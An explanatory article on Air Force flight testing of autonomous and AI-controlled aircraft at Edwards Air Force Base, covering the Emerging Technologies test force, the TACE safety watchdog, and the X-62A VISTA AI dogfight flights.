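# The Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force and AI flight testing at Edwards Air Force Base

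## What is the Emerging Technologies test force, and who else tests AI aircraft at Edwards?

The Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force (ET-CTF) was a U.S. Air Force flight-test unit at Edwards Air Force Base, in California's Mojave Desert. The base's 412th Test Wing set it up in July 2016 to work out how to test new and unfinished technology, especially autonomous aircraft. In June 2023 the wing placed it under an older squadron and renamed it the Emerging Technologies Integrated Test Force (ET-ITF). It is now called the Experimental Test Force, and most of its public work in 2026 concerns small drones.

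Other units at Edwards also fly AI-controlled aircraft, and public accounts often fail to distinguish between them. The Air Force Test Pilot School and its partners conducted the best-known AI flights at the base, in which a modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA flew dogfights. Another test force supports the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. The ET-CTF contributed mostly earlier, by finding safe ways to test AI software in flight.

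### Flight testing and autonomy

Developmental flight testing evaluates an aircraft while its makers can still change it. Engineers predict how the aircraft will behave at a given speed and altitude, a crew flies it there, and the team compares the measurements with the prediction before trying anything harder. Operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can use the aircraft in something like combat. The 412th Test Wing belongs to the Air Force Test Center, which does developmental testing for aircraft, weapons and space systems. In *AFTC reshapes developmental test for faster capability delivery*, Arellano includes autonomy among the center's emerging subjects.

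Deciding how much to test always involves a tradeoff between risk and delay. Lt. Col. Michael Pacini, whose squadron took over the Emerging Technologies unit in 2023, described the extremes to Prince in *The AI Test Force*. Combat crews would take on all the risk if nothing were tested, and they would never get the aircraft if testing never ended.

Combined test forces do much of this work at Edwards. Each puts military, civilian government and contractor staff in one unit, so the company building an aircraft and the service that may buy it can plan flights together and look at the same data.

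Autonomy here means software that chooses an aircraft's actions without a human commanding each one. A simple autopilot holds the heading and height that a pilot has set, while an autonomous system gets a broader task, such as searching an area, and works out how to do it. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) defines an autonomous system by its ability to devise a suitable course of action in circumstances that nobody anticipated. Co-author Christopher Eaton was the ET-CTF's chief engineer at the time.

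Programmers can write the rules for such a system by hand, or they can let a machine-learning program derive its behavior from data. An AI agent, in this field, is a program, usually trained by machine learning, that reads the aircraft's situation and issues flight commands. Col. James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School in 2024, explained the difference to Prince with a car. Cruise control follows a written rule: hold 30 miles an hour until the driver says stop. Writing enough rules of that kind for New York traffic, with its jaywalkers and stray cyclists, would be a hopeless job, and machine learning offers a way around it. The price is that people find a learned program hard to inspect. Ask it to do the same thing twice, Valpiani said, and it may do two different things. (A trained network often gives the same answer to exactly the same input. But two flights never supply exactly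 the same input, and a small difference in position can tip the program into another maneuver.)

Human control of an aircraft is usually described in terms of a "loop." A human *in* the loop commands what the aircraft does, as with most remotely piloted aircraft. A human *on* the loop supervises and can step in, but does not command each action. Capt. Riley Livermore, who led the ET-CTF's autonomy work, drew this distinction in Thuloweit's *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*, which covers a February 2019 flight in which an algorithm commanded one of the unit's small drones. Either arrangement can be used with written rules or a learned agent, and one aircraft can use both, with a person in the loop for firing a weapon and on the loop for the rest of the flight.

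### Riley's problem

The wing created the ET-CTF because it kept receiving commercial and experimental projects that were too small for its existing test forces, which worked on fast and expensive aircraft. The new unit would take projects costing in the thousands of dollars, its director, Maj. Dan Riley, said in *New test force focuses on autonomy*. The wing activated the unit in early July, and a photograph in Air Force Materiel Command's *New CTF focuses on autonomy, small UAS, new technologies* shows Riley presenting it to the wing's flying units on October 3, 2016.

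Riley wanted the wing to have test methods ready before the technology arrived. Autonomy was the main concern. He said the Air Force already had more work than people to do it, and autonomous systems might relieve the shortage. He started with small drones because they were cheap, widely available and, in his view, the primary test bed for autonomy. Edwards could also offer companies restricted airspace, where they could fly in ways that federal aviation rules forbade elsewhere. Riley thought these companies were far ahead of the Defense Department and that the wing could learn from them in return.

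The unit's first test was a modest one for the wing's range squadron, which wanted to know whether a quadcopter carrying a transmitter could help calibrate the antennas that receive data from test aircraft. It had little to do with autonomy. Riley had planned the flight for the end of November, but the unit completed it on February 13, 2017 (Thuloweit, 2017, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts its first test*). *Small UAS helps Edwards fire fighters during exercise* (Thuloweit) describes other early work, in which the unit's drones helped the base's firefighters and bomb-disposal crews respond to a simulated B-52 crash on the dry lakebed.

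The harder question was how to approve a flight without knowing what the aircraft would do. Riley gave the example of a drone ordered to survey an area. The testers expect it to take a certain route based on the terrain and weather, but it takes another. "But is that okay? Maybe it is or maybe not," he said. He wanted plans and regulations that would let him tell the operations group commander, "I don't know what it's going to do ..."

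In a conventional test, a mismatch with the prediction is a reason to stop. If a wing bends more than the engineers calculated, they have misunderstood the wing. With autonomy, a mismatch may be harmless, or it may be the reason for using the software, which might have found a better route than the testers had in mind. Someone has to decide before takeoff which unexpected choices are acceptable, even though nobody has seen the aircraft make them yet.

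A route planner that uses written rules instead of machine learning can also surprise its testers if it meets conditions they did not foresee, though they can trace the rule afterward. Lutz and colleagues attribute the problem to perception, because an autonomous aircraft acts on its picture of the world and testers cannot control the world closely enough to know what that picture will be. Losing a sensor or radio link changes the picture, and an enemy who feeds the aircraft false information might change it too. A test plan that checks a list of requirements under fixed conditions will therefore miss much of what the aircraft could do.

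One solution is to approve limits instead of routes. The tester doesn't need to know which way the drone will turn if something dependable keeps it inside the test area and away from other aircraft. The ET-CTF did this with TACE, software from Johns Hopkins University that can shut off the autonomy.

By 2021 the unit had outgrown its thousands-of-dollars beginnings. Under Lt. Col. Adam Brooks, it carried out tests of software from Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory autonomy program, on the jet-powered MQ-20 Avenger. According to the laboratory's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event*, the Avenger was the first aircraft from the military's largest class of drones that the unit had worked on.

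### The reorganization of 2023

On June 7, 2023, Brooks handed command to Maj. Phillip Woodhull, and the ET-CTF became the ET-ITF. The word "integrated" in the new name reflected the unit's changed rank in the wing's structure. Edwards Air Force Base's *Airpower Foundations Combined Test Force Ready for Flight at Edwards* (2023) describes a new combined test force, Airpower Foundations, which contains the ET-ITF and two other integrated test forces that test the F-16 fighter and the T-7A, a new jet trainer. The 416th Flight Test Squadron, under Pacini at the time, leads all three.

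The official reasons for putting the ET-CTF in a squadron were mostly about people. Until then it had been a "satellite unit" that drew its airmen from across the base. In a squadron it would have colleagues with long experience of conventional flight testing, and they in turn would learn its quicker, more experimental habits. The wing expected this contact to help high-risk projects and the T-7A. Woodhull hoped to get ideas into flight faster. The three forces share what the wing calls a "matrix of resources," which usually means that staff and equipment go to whichever project needs them, though the wing did not publish a list of what they share.

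When the unit joined the squadron, it kept its buildings at North Base, a separate part of Edwards, for projects such as the Air Force's work with the electric air-taxi company Joby Aviation. Air Force Test Center's *Emerging Tech CTF Joins 416th FLTS* describes a planned 4,652-square-foot extension to the squadron's headquarters that would bring staff closer to the X-62A team and others. These details come from the wing's own announcements, written in the month of the merger, which describe what it hoped would happen. It is harder to find out whether the merger sped anything up.

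James Tucker, the wing's historian, told Robinson in *Experimental flights at Edwards Air Force Base* that autonomy needs "a very different approach than normal testing." He said the ET-ITF's specialists were skilled at planning tests to limit the danger to the aircraft and the surrounding airspace.

### The Experimental Test Force

The unit changed its name again, to the Experimental Test Force, between spring 2024, when Air Force interviews still called it the ET-ITF, and January 2026. Kohler confirms in *Collaboration between Hermeus and Edwards reflects Experimental Test Force investment* that it is the same organization, still within Airpower Foundations. Maj. Christopher Vorgert commanded it by January 2026, and Duchscherer and Kohler (2026) also name David Freeman as a leader in *Experimental Test Force partners with Griffiss Institute to bridge sUAS industry engagement*.

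In 2025 the test force also worked on a jet that was not autonomous, the remotely piloted Quarterhorse Mk 1, which the company Hermeus flew from the Edwards lakebed in May. The test force helped Hermeus through a new way of certifying that an aircraft is fit to fly. Contractors led the testing while the Air Force oversaw it, and the wing's engineers used a 2024 law that speeds up federal waivers for remotely piloted aircraft. Col. Thomas Tauer, the wing's commander, told Kohler that this was useful experience ahead of the demands CCAs might bring. The connection to the CCA program is procedural and does not put the unit in charge of flying the new jets.

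Most of the recent record concerns small drones. In December 2025 the unit and the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees military contracts, held the first "Game of Drones," a week of experiments on the lakebed with six companies and engineers from the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Edwards launches "Game of Drones" to help deliver Drone Dominance* (Kohler) reports that the event took less than four months from idea to execution. The challenges at the July 2026 edition included designing, assembling and flying a drone in one day, and *Newest sUAS technology demonstrated at Game of Drones 26-2* (Casem, 2026) lists autonomous flight and swarming among the aims. In *'Game of Drones' highlights Edwards Air Force Base* (Kaneshiro, 2026), Col. Dustin Thomas of the Defense Contract Management Agency says the events should gather performance data and users' opinions in one place, because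 the military cannot evaluate low-cost drones built from commercial parts exactly as it does traditional systems.

The latest public account of the unit's work, Nieberg's *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* (November 3, 2026), describes a flapping-wing drone that sensors failed to detect at the September event. The trial tested the drone's disguise rather than its decision-making. The unit still does some autonomy work. Griffiss Institute's *T3 Open House @ Edwards AFB*, an invitation to companies for March 2026, offered meetings with the unit's autonomy team and a look at airspace reserved for drones and autonomy. But the unit in 2026 looks more like Riley's original small-drone shop than an AI air-combat team.

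### Who tests what

The Test Pilot School is also part of the 412th Test Wing (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*), which helps explain the confusion. The school's research division manages the X-62A program, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. It was still flying AI agents on the aircraft in 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* page reported 27 autonomous intercepts across eight flights.

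The Air Dominance Combined Test Force grew out of the F-22 fighter's test force in June 2023, within days of the change at Emerging Technologies. A March 2026 photo caption in DVIDS's *Combined Test Forces at Edwards collaborate for test efficiency* (2026) identifies the 411th Flight Test Squadron as part of the force. Edwards Air Force Base lists the July 2026 live-fire test of a CCA under the force's news. This connects the force to the program but doesn't show how much of the test it ran.

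| Unit | Parent organization | Aircraft | Part in autonomy testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-CTF, later ET-ITF, now Experimental Test Force | 412th Test Wing, Edwards; under the 416th Flight Test Squadron since 2023 | Small drones; MQ-20 Avenger for Skyborg | Test methods, safety software, experiments with industry |
| Air Force Test Pilot School | 412th Test Wing, Edwards | X-62A VISTA | AI agents in flight, with safety pilots aboard |
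| Air Dominance Combined Test Force | 412th Test Wing, Edwards; 411th Flight Test Squadron | F-22; CCA prototypes | Support for CCA testing |
| 96th Test Wing | Air Force Test Center; based at Eglin, Florida | Modified F-16s | Autonomy on crewed fighters |

The Experimental Operations Unit, which flew a CCA prototype, the YFQ-44A, at Edwards in 2026, is separate from the similarly named Experimental Test Force. The operations unit's job is to start working out tactics for such aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026).

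The X-62A and CCA flights were not primarily the work of the Emerging Technologies unit under any of its names. Its link is especially weak to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that put AI agents into dogfights. In DARPA (2023), the program's manager thanked the Test Pilot School, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the contractors, but did not mention the ET-CTF. He also said that ACE had skipped a planned phase with subscale aircraft and gone straight to the X-62A, which may have removed the stage best suited to a unit used to small aircraft.

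No public document appears to describe the ET-CTF as directly involved in ACE, but some connections make informal help plausible. In July 2019 the unit's chief engineer, Jeff Jessen, told Casem, in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*, that the unit hoped to test autonomy doing "air combat-type maneuvers." The Johns Hopkins laboratory that developed TACE later supplied one of the AI programs that flew on the X-62A. The 2023 reorganization notice listed the X-62A among the projects that had historically needed "consistent collaboration."

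## How can testers safely fly software whose actions they cannot predict?

The ET-CTF relied on TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments), a program that is simpler than the autonomy software and can cut it off. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland developed TACE with Pentagon money. APL had demonstrated autonomous drones for years, and observers asked, "how do we know this will really work?" Bill D'Amico, who proposed TACE with two colleagues, told Barton in *Testing Without Being a Tester* (2025) that the observers were right to ask, and that an autonomous system was "just a toy" without rigorous testing.

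### Between the autonomy and the autopilot

On the unit's drones, the autonomy computer chose where to go and the autopilot worked the controls to get there. TACE relayed commands, such as the next point to fly to, from the autonomy computer to the autopilot. It also sent the autonomy computer the aircraft's position, speed and orientation.

The watchdog, the safety part of TACE, compares the aircraft's state with limits that the test director sets before takeoff. Lutz and colleagues describe four kinds of limit: an airspace boundary (either an outer fence or a no-go zone inside it), a minimum distance from other aircraft, loss of the radio link to the ground, and limits on the aircraft itself, such as a maximum bank angle.

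Lowman and Van Besien (2017), in *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog*, describe how the watchdog responds when a drone crosses a boundary. It disconnects the autonomy from the autopilot and switches on a path planner, a simple program that steers the drone back inside. The watchdog then switches the planner off, and the drone loiters until the test directors resume the test and the autonomy regains control. If the drone has come too close to another aircraft, the watchdog switches on an obstacle-avoidance program instead. In the unit's 2019 flights, the drone responded to a violation by flying to a preset safe location and circling there. The director could then repeat the scenario or move on to the next one, so a violation did not have to end the day's flying.

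Eaton, Chong and Maciejewski point out in *Services-Based Testing of Autonomy (SBTA)* (2017) that a drone can check its own position and bank angle but may need the ground station to tell it where other aircraft are. If the radio fails, the watchdog could lose track of those aircraft, which is a good reason to treat a lost link as a violation. The watchdog runs on board, so it can respond to a lost link without help from the ground. While the link works, safety messages go to the front of the queue. An emergency stop waits for at most one ordinary message, according to Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (2015).

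The testers at Edwards also worried that a malfunction in the autonomy could disable the watchdog, so they had APL put the two on separate Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. As a backup, a person with the drone's ordinary radio controller could bypass the watchdog and command the autopilot directly.

D'Amico said a test director might handle the whole job alone for two slow drones flying a simple mission, but not for a fast swarm, a flight beyond line of sight or a drone that has lost its test link.

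The watchdog can also have faults. APL based the first version on software for a NASA solar probe, whose engineers expected one fault at a time. A drone can leave its area and approach another aircraft at the same time, so Lowman and Van Besien tried a version that ranks several dangers by urgency. In simulation, a hostile aircraft that simply chased the drone sent both aircraft back and forth across the boundary. In another early test, the watchdog's model had no state that matched the situation, and the simulated aircraft was left adrift.

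Testers set up the watchdog anew for each test, so they will sometimes make errors like this. Lowman and Van Besien proposed using formal verification to prove mathematically that the watchdog always has at least one valid state. Their APL colleagues D'Amico and Young accepted in *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018) that test tools would need stricter methods, but warned that overly strict ones could dramatically slow the fielding of autonomous systems.

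### Simulated wingmen and lost GPS

Because TACE controls what the autonomy computer receives, testers can also use it to add simulated aircraft and vehicles to a real flight. This is called live-virtual-constructive testing. The live part is a real aircraft, the virtual part is a simulated aircraft that a person flies, and the constructive part is a simulated aircraft or vehicle that software controls.

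In Thuloweit, Livermore gives the example of a single real drone flying in formation with a virtual wingman, with simulated sensors and a simulated loss of GPS. Eaton and colleagues add simulated threats, terrain and communications failures. The testers can take GPS away from the autonomy alone, while the autopilot and watchdog presumably go on using the drone's true position, and if the autonomy then flies into its virtual wingman, the collision does no damage.

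In one scenario that Lutz and colleagues describe, two small drones searched part of Edwards for a simulated ground vehicle. The first drone to detect it passed the position to the second, which flew over to join in and broke the minimum-distance limit, creating a real danger of collision. The watchdogs stopped the search and sent the drones to different loiter points.

Simulation also made up for the limits of cheap aircraft. The Lynx, the small drone used in these tests, could carry only 1.6 pounds, too little for many sensors testers might want to try.

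Scheidt and colleagues give a more fundamental reason to use simulated opponents. They argue that testers should judge whether the aircraft's actions serve the mission, because no list of requirements can cover every situation. That depends partly on how other people and machines react to those actions, which testers can't observe when the aircraft flies alone over an empty lakebed.

### The flights of 2019 and 2020

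The ET-CTF planned to test each aircraft in steps. Eaton and colleagues wanted testers to check the basic aircraft first, then the new computers and their connections, and only then the autonomy. If a drone flew badly at the last step, they would already know that the airframe and wiring worked.

| Date | Aircraft | Speed | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26–28, 2019 | Lynx, a hand-launched electric drone | About 30 knots | Try TACE with an algorithm in command | Turned back near a virtual border; tracked a simulated vehicle |
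| July 25, 2019 | Shockwave, a 12-foot jet | About 250 knots | Check that TACE could take over a faster aircraft | Wing's announcement gives none |
| March 2020 (five flights) | BVM Renegade, a slightly larger jet | About 200 knots | Check the aircraft and tune its autopilot | Unit judged it a viable test bed |

The speeds for the jets are what the aircraft could do, and the testers may have flown them more slowly.

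The Lynx flights are the clearest test of autonomy because the drone followed a target without human commands. The wing called them the unit's first, but Lutz and colleagues had already reported ten Lynx scenarios in 2018. APL may have run those earlier flights itself, since the unit had given it three of the aircraft to modify.

The July flight used the autonomy mainly to trigger TACE, the watchdog. Jessen, the chief engineer, told Casem that the plan was to let the jet fly itself out of bounds so that TACE would take over and bring it to a safe point. Casem's article did not report whether the takeover worked.

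In Casem's *ET-CTF completes new test bed flight tests*, Capt. Steve DiMaio described the Renegade flights as functional checks. They did not test autonomy, although the wing called the jet an "autonomous aircraft test bed." The pandemic then put further flights on hold. The Renegade could carry more equipment than the Shockwave and stay up longer, though it was not necessarily faster. Both jets supported the Skyborg program.

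### Where the watchdog must step in

Going from 30 to 250 knots makes the watchdog's job much harder. The following illustration uses round numbers and no flight data. In a level turn, the radius is

r = v² / (g tan φ)

where v is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and φ is the bank angle. Suppose a drone is flying straight at a boundary. The watchdog takes one second to react, and the drone then banks at 60 degrees and turns until it is flying alongside the boundary. It needs room for one turn radius, plus the distance it covers during the delay.

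For a drone flying at 30 knots, or about 15 meters per second, the turn radius is 14 meters and the delay adds 15, so the watchdog must step in about 30 meters before the boundary. For a jet at 250 knots, the radius is about 970 meters and the delay adds 129, so the watchdog must step in about 1,100 meters before it. The radius grows with the square of the speed, so the jet, at about eight times the drone's speed, has about seventy times its turn radius. Halving the delay would cut the drone's margin by a quarter but would hardly help the jet, which needs most of the distance for the turn itself.

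These figures are optimistic because they are for a 60-degree bank, a hard turn in which the wings have to produce lift equal to twice the aircraft's weight. At 30 degrees, the jet's turn radius would be about 2.9 kilometers. A real aircraft also takes time to roll into the turn, and the wind may be pushing it toward the boundary.

In Lowman and Van Besien's simplest example, the watchdog reacts only when the aircraft reaches the edge of its box, so testers would have to draw the box well inside the real boundary. The jet's 1,100-meter margin on every side would leave no usable space in a square test area 2.2 kilometers across. The experimental watchdog ran its checks once per second, which by itself could cause the one-second delay in the example.

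With a wide margin, the watchdog can also interrupt the autonomy before testers find out whether it would have turned away by itself. A watchdog could avoid some of these needless interruptions by calculating the margin from the aircraft's current speed, heading and bank angle. However, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists defining a safety boundary that depends on several variables, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge. So the Lynx's success at 30 knots is weak evidence that TACE would have worked on the Shockwave, and the missing result from July matters.

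### What the watchdog leaves untested

The watchdog guards only against hazards that someone has specified, so Scheidt and colleagues' claim that TACE provides "guaranteed safe testing" is too strong. If the test director sets a fence but no minimum altitude, a drone can descend into the ground in the middle of the test area without breaking a rule. APL included an altitude floor in later demonstrations, but testers have to think of each such limit in advance.

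The watchdog also needs to know where the aircraft is. *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (2016), a patent by APL's David Scheidt, describes a design with navigation and radio equipment separate from the vehicle's own. That would help if the vehicle's equipment failed, but the watchdog still couldn't enforce a limit that the testers had forgotten to include.

Even a perfect watchdog would not show that the autonomy makes good decisions. A drone could circle uselessly for an hour without breaking any limits. Testers can record that it failed to find its target, but they also need to know why, for example whether the sensors missed the target or the program detected it and ignored it. In 2015 Scheidt and colleagues wrote that this kind of analysis was a significant challenge and still under development. Ten years later, the Department of Defense's guidebook still said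 that resources for recording an autonomous system's internal reasoning were lacking.

D'Amico's description of TACE is more modest than the 2015 claim. He told Barton that it used "simple guardrails" and was a starting framework for testing AI, without a focus on any specific algorithm. I think the flights support this description. TACE is still useful because testers can try riskier situations when they have a dependable way to end them, and they are likely to learn the most about the software in those situations.

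### Official guidance since 2023

The ET-CTF worked out its methods before the Air Force had general rules for testing AI. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee report that the Air Force requested, found that most of this testing was ad hoc and that the Air Force had no service-wide policies or infrastructure for testing autonomous systems. The committee said the projects it reviewed had mostly followed sound commercial practices, but it doubted that improvised methods would work at a larger scale. It wanted a general or senior civilian to take charge of AI testing across the service.

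The Department of Defense has now published some of the missing guidance. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For developmental testing, the department published its guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and its guidebook on autonomous systems that September. The September guidebook recommends runtime assurance, the general name for watchdogs like TACE, and refers readers to the 2015 TACE paper. Testers do not have to follow the guidebook's advice.

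Johns Hopkins APL also agreed to supply TACE to a program outside the ET-CTF, Autonomy Prime, which the Air Force uses to try out companies' autonomy software quickly and cheaply.

Oversight has been slower to develop. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's use of AI in general. The office that oversees responsible military AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials also told the auditors that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

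## What did the AI flights of the X-62A show?

The X-62A flights showed that AI agents trained in simulation could fly a full-size fighter through close-range combat with a crewed F-16 without a safety pilot having to take over. The public learned much less about how well the agents fought, because officials treated the results as classified. Until 2026, the agents had an easier job than a fighter pilot because they did not have to find the opponent with the aircraft's own sensors.

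### An F-16 that imitates other aircraft

The ET-CTF needed TACE because its drones had nobody aboard to take the controls. The X-62A has two seats, and the Test Pilot School had used it to test experimental flight controls for about two decades before an AI agent first flew it.

The aircraft first flew in 1992 as the NF-16D, and its purpose was to imitate other aircraft. *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001) describes how it does this. When the test pilot in the front seat moves the stick, a computer calculates how the imitated aircraft would respond, then moves the F-16's control surfaces to produce the same motion. The simplest method is to change how strongly the F-16 reacts to the stick and to its own movements. In a more general method, called model following, the computer runs a mathematical model of the other aircraft and makes the F-16 track it. The match is imperfect because the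 F-16's actuators, which move the control surfaces, add a delay.

An upgrade completed in 2022 added a new Model Following Algorithm and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which lets an outside program fly the aircraft. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), SACS sends the program the aircraft's state and translates the program's commands for the control layers below. For example, SACS converts a command for 4 g into a pitch rate, and the lower layers calculate how far to move each control surface. For the ACE flights, Johns Hopkins APL added software called ADOM, which connected each team's agent to the aircraft and supplied simulated weapons.

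In the first AI flights, the X-62A imitated an ordinary F-16. The ACE agents had trained on a mathematical model of an F-16, and the imitation presumably let engineers make the real aircraft behave more like that model.

The experimental software runs alongside the F-16's original flight-control computer, according to Calspan (2022), a contractor on the simulation system. A separate safety system, which The Air Current dates to the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot, who can also disconnect the software manually. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to be going badly for a moment after a trip.

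Immature software can fly on the X-62A because engineers left the safety trips unchanged in the 2022 upgrade. The aircraft's safety does not depend on the experimental computers, so the team can change the programs on them without a long approval process. In 2001 a change took less than an hour. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots," but said every one of their test flights counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

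The protection restricts what an agent can try. In 2001 the aircraft could pull at most 6.8 g with the simulation system on, while a standard F-16 can pull 9 g.

### Learning to dogfight in simulation

DARPA began ACE in 2019 and held the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020 to reduce risk before flying any aircraft. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against each other, one on one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second.

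An agent scored by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, extending from its own nose. The damage per second depended on the distance d, in feet:

damage = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000

The opponent took no damage outside that range. It lost health twice as fast at a distance of 500 feet as at 1,750 feet, so the rule encouraged agents to get close. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

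Lockheed Martin trained its agent by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error form of machine learning. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received numbers describing both aircraft and set its aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The training program rewarded results such as damage to the opponent and made the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward, so nobody had to tell it which maneuver to fly.

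An untrained agent has a problem, because it may never get its nose onto the opponent and so never earn a reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues dealt with this by adding smaller rewards, based on expert knowledge of air combat, for progress toward a shot. They also used a method that rewards variety. The agent learns to maximize the expected total of

r + αH

over the fight, where r is the reward at each moment, H measures how varied the agent's choices are, and α sets how much variety is worth. Without the second term, an agent can settle on the first tactic that works and stop looking for a better one. The finished agent contained three separately trained programs with different rewards, and a fourth that chose which of them should fly at each moment.

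The winning agent in the trials beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, and Lockheed Martin's agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course by the same score. But the agents had exact data on the opponent's position, speed and attitude, which a human pilot has to judge mostly by eye. They could also fly in ways that no real pilot would accept. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The 5–0 scores are good evidence that reinforcement learning can find strong tactics for simulated dogfights, but they only weakly indicate how it would perform in real combat.

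### The flights of December 2022

Before any live flight, the teams had to add structural limits and training rules. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that the company's agents flew millions of simulated dogfights a day in a league where the best ones faced steadily stronger opponents. To qualify for flight, an agent had to win more than 90 percent of the fights it began with an advantage and lose fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. Engineers then ran the agent on real aircraft hardware on the ground.

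The preparation could take years. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that a joint Air Force and MIT team did it in six months with an unusual type of neural network. Search, an Air Force test pilot, also says that ACE cost tens of millions of dollars and needed hundreds of specialists.

AI agents first flew the X-62A in 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022. Agents from Autonomous Air Combat Operations, a program of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), fought a simulated aircraft beyond visual range. DARPA's ACE agents fought at close range against simulated aircraft that other AI programs controlled. Engineers could swap one program's agent for the other's in minutes, and in several cases pilots completed tests for both programs within hours.

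All the opponents were simulated, so the flights mainly tested whether agents trained on a model could control a real jet, which they did. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results," without explaining them.

According to Shield AI, pilots on its early flights found that its agent closed too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. That habit had presumably earned high scores in simulation. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. The company added the rule to the agent's training and says precision and safety improved at once.

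### The dogfights of 2023

After more flights in April 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks in September flying against a crewed F-16. The agents began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew nose to nose. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their combined speed as they approached head-on at about 600 miles per hour each, fast enough to cover 2,000 feet in just over a second. Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, described the aircraft as flying at Mach 2.

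The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software across 21 test flights. Kohler calls this software "flight-critical," which seems to contradict Thurling and Landers. The agents were flying the aircraft, but the trips and the safety pilots could take control from them. Accounts differ on whether the 21 flights included the dogfights or came before them. Defense News counts the flights from December 2022 to September 2023, which would include the dogfights and fits Kohler's use of 21 as a total.

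The safety trips keep the aircraft within its own limits. The team also had training rules to keep the two jets apart, which APL built into the software. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the limits that would stop a fight. Daleo reports in *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* that DARPA said the agents followed all the training rules.

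The two pilots aboard the X-62A never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is the most important result officials released, but the Air Force did not say how many automatic safety trips occurred, and a trip can end an agent's turn at the controls before a pilot decides to act. The sample is also small. Even if no pilot intervened in any of the 21 flights, that record would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of about one intervention in every eight flights. And the software kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same agent.

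Hefron and Valpiani, the school's commandant, would not say how often the AI won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that some agents were already beating human pilots. It gave no scores or conditions, so nobody outside the program can tell whether the agents won most fights or only those they started with an advantage.

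The dogfights were also simpler than combat. The X-62A faced one opponent at a time, although APL had run two-against-one fights in simulation. According to Search, the opponent's jet sent its own data to the agent, fewer than 100 numbers describing where it was and what it was doing. An enemy would not send its position, so in combat an agent would have to rely on sensors, which can produce megabits of data per second, some of it wrong. The flights therefore tested how an agent maneuvers when it has accurate data about its opponent, but not whether it can get that information from sensors.

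### Do pilots trust the agents?

ACE's stated aim was to build pilots' trust in the AI, so that a pilot could manage a wider battle while the AI handled the close-range flying. Researchers wanted that trust to match the AI's real ability, because a pilot who trusted it too little would keep watching it, and one who trusted it too much could miss a dangerous mistake.

Research on pilots' trust in AI began with test pilots flying L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. SoarTech, a contractor, combined such data with records of how pilots used the system to build a model of their trust, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human–AI Trust*. The next step was to compare that trust with what the AI agents could do. In January 2023 the Test Pilot School hosted a simulator event for the same research, which DARPA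 planned to follow with flights on the X-62A.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, measured pilots' gaze, head position, workload and trust during live combat maneuvers. The pilots did other combat tasks while an AI agent appeared to fly the aircraft. An aid that guided their attention improved their performance, reduced workload and increased trust. But the agent's control was simulated, so the experiment is better evidence about the attention aid than about whether the ACE agents deserve that trust.

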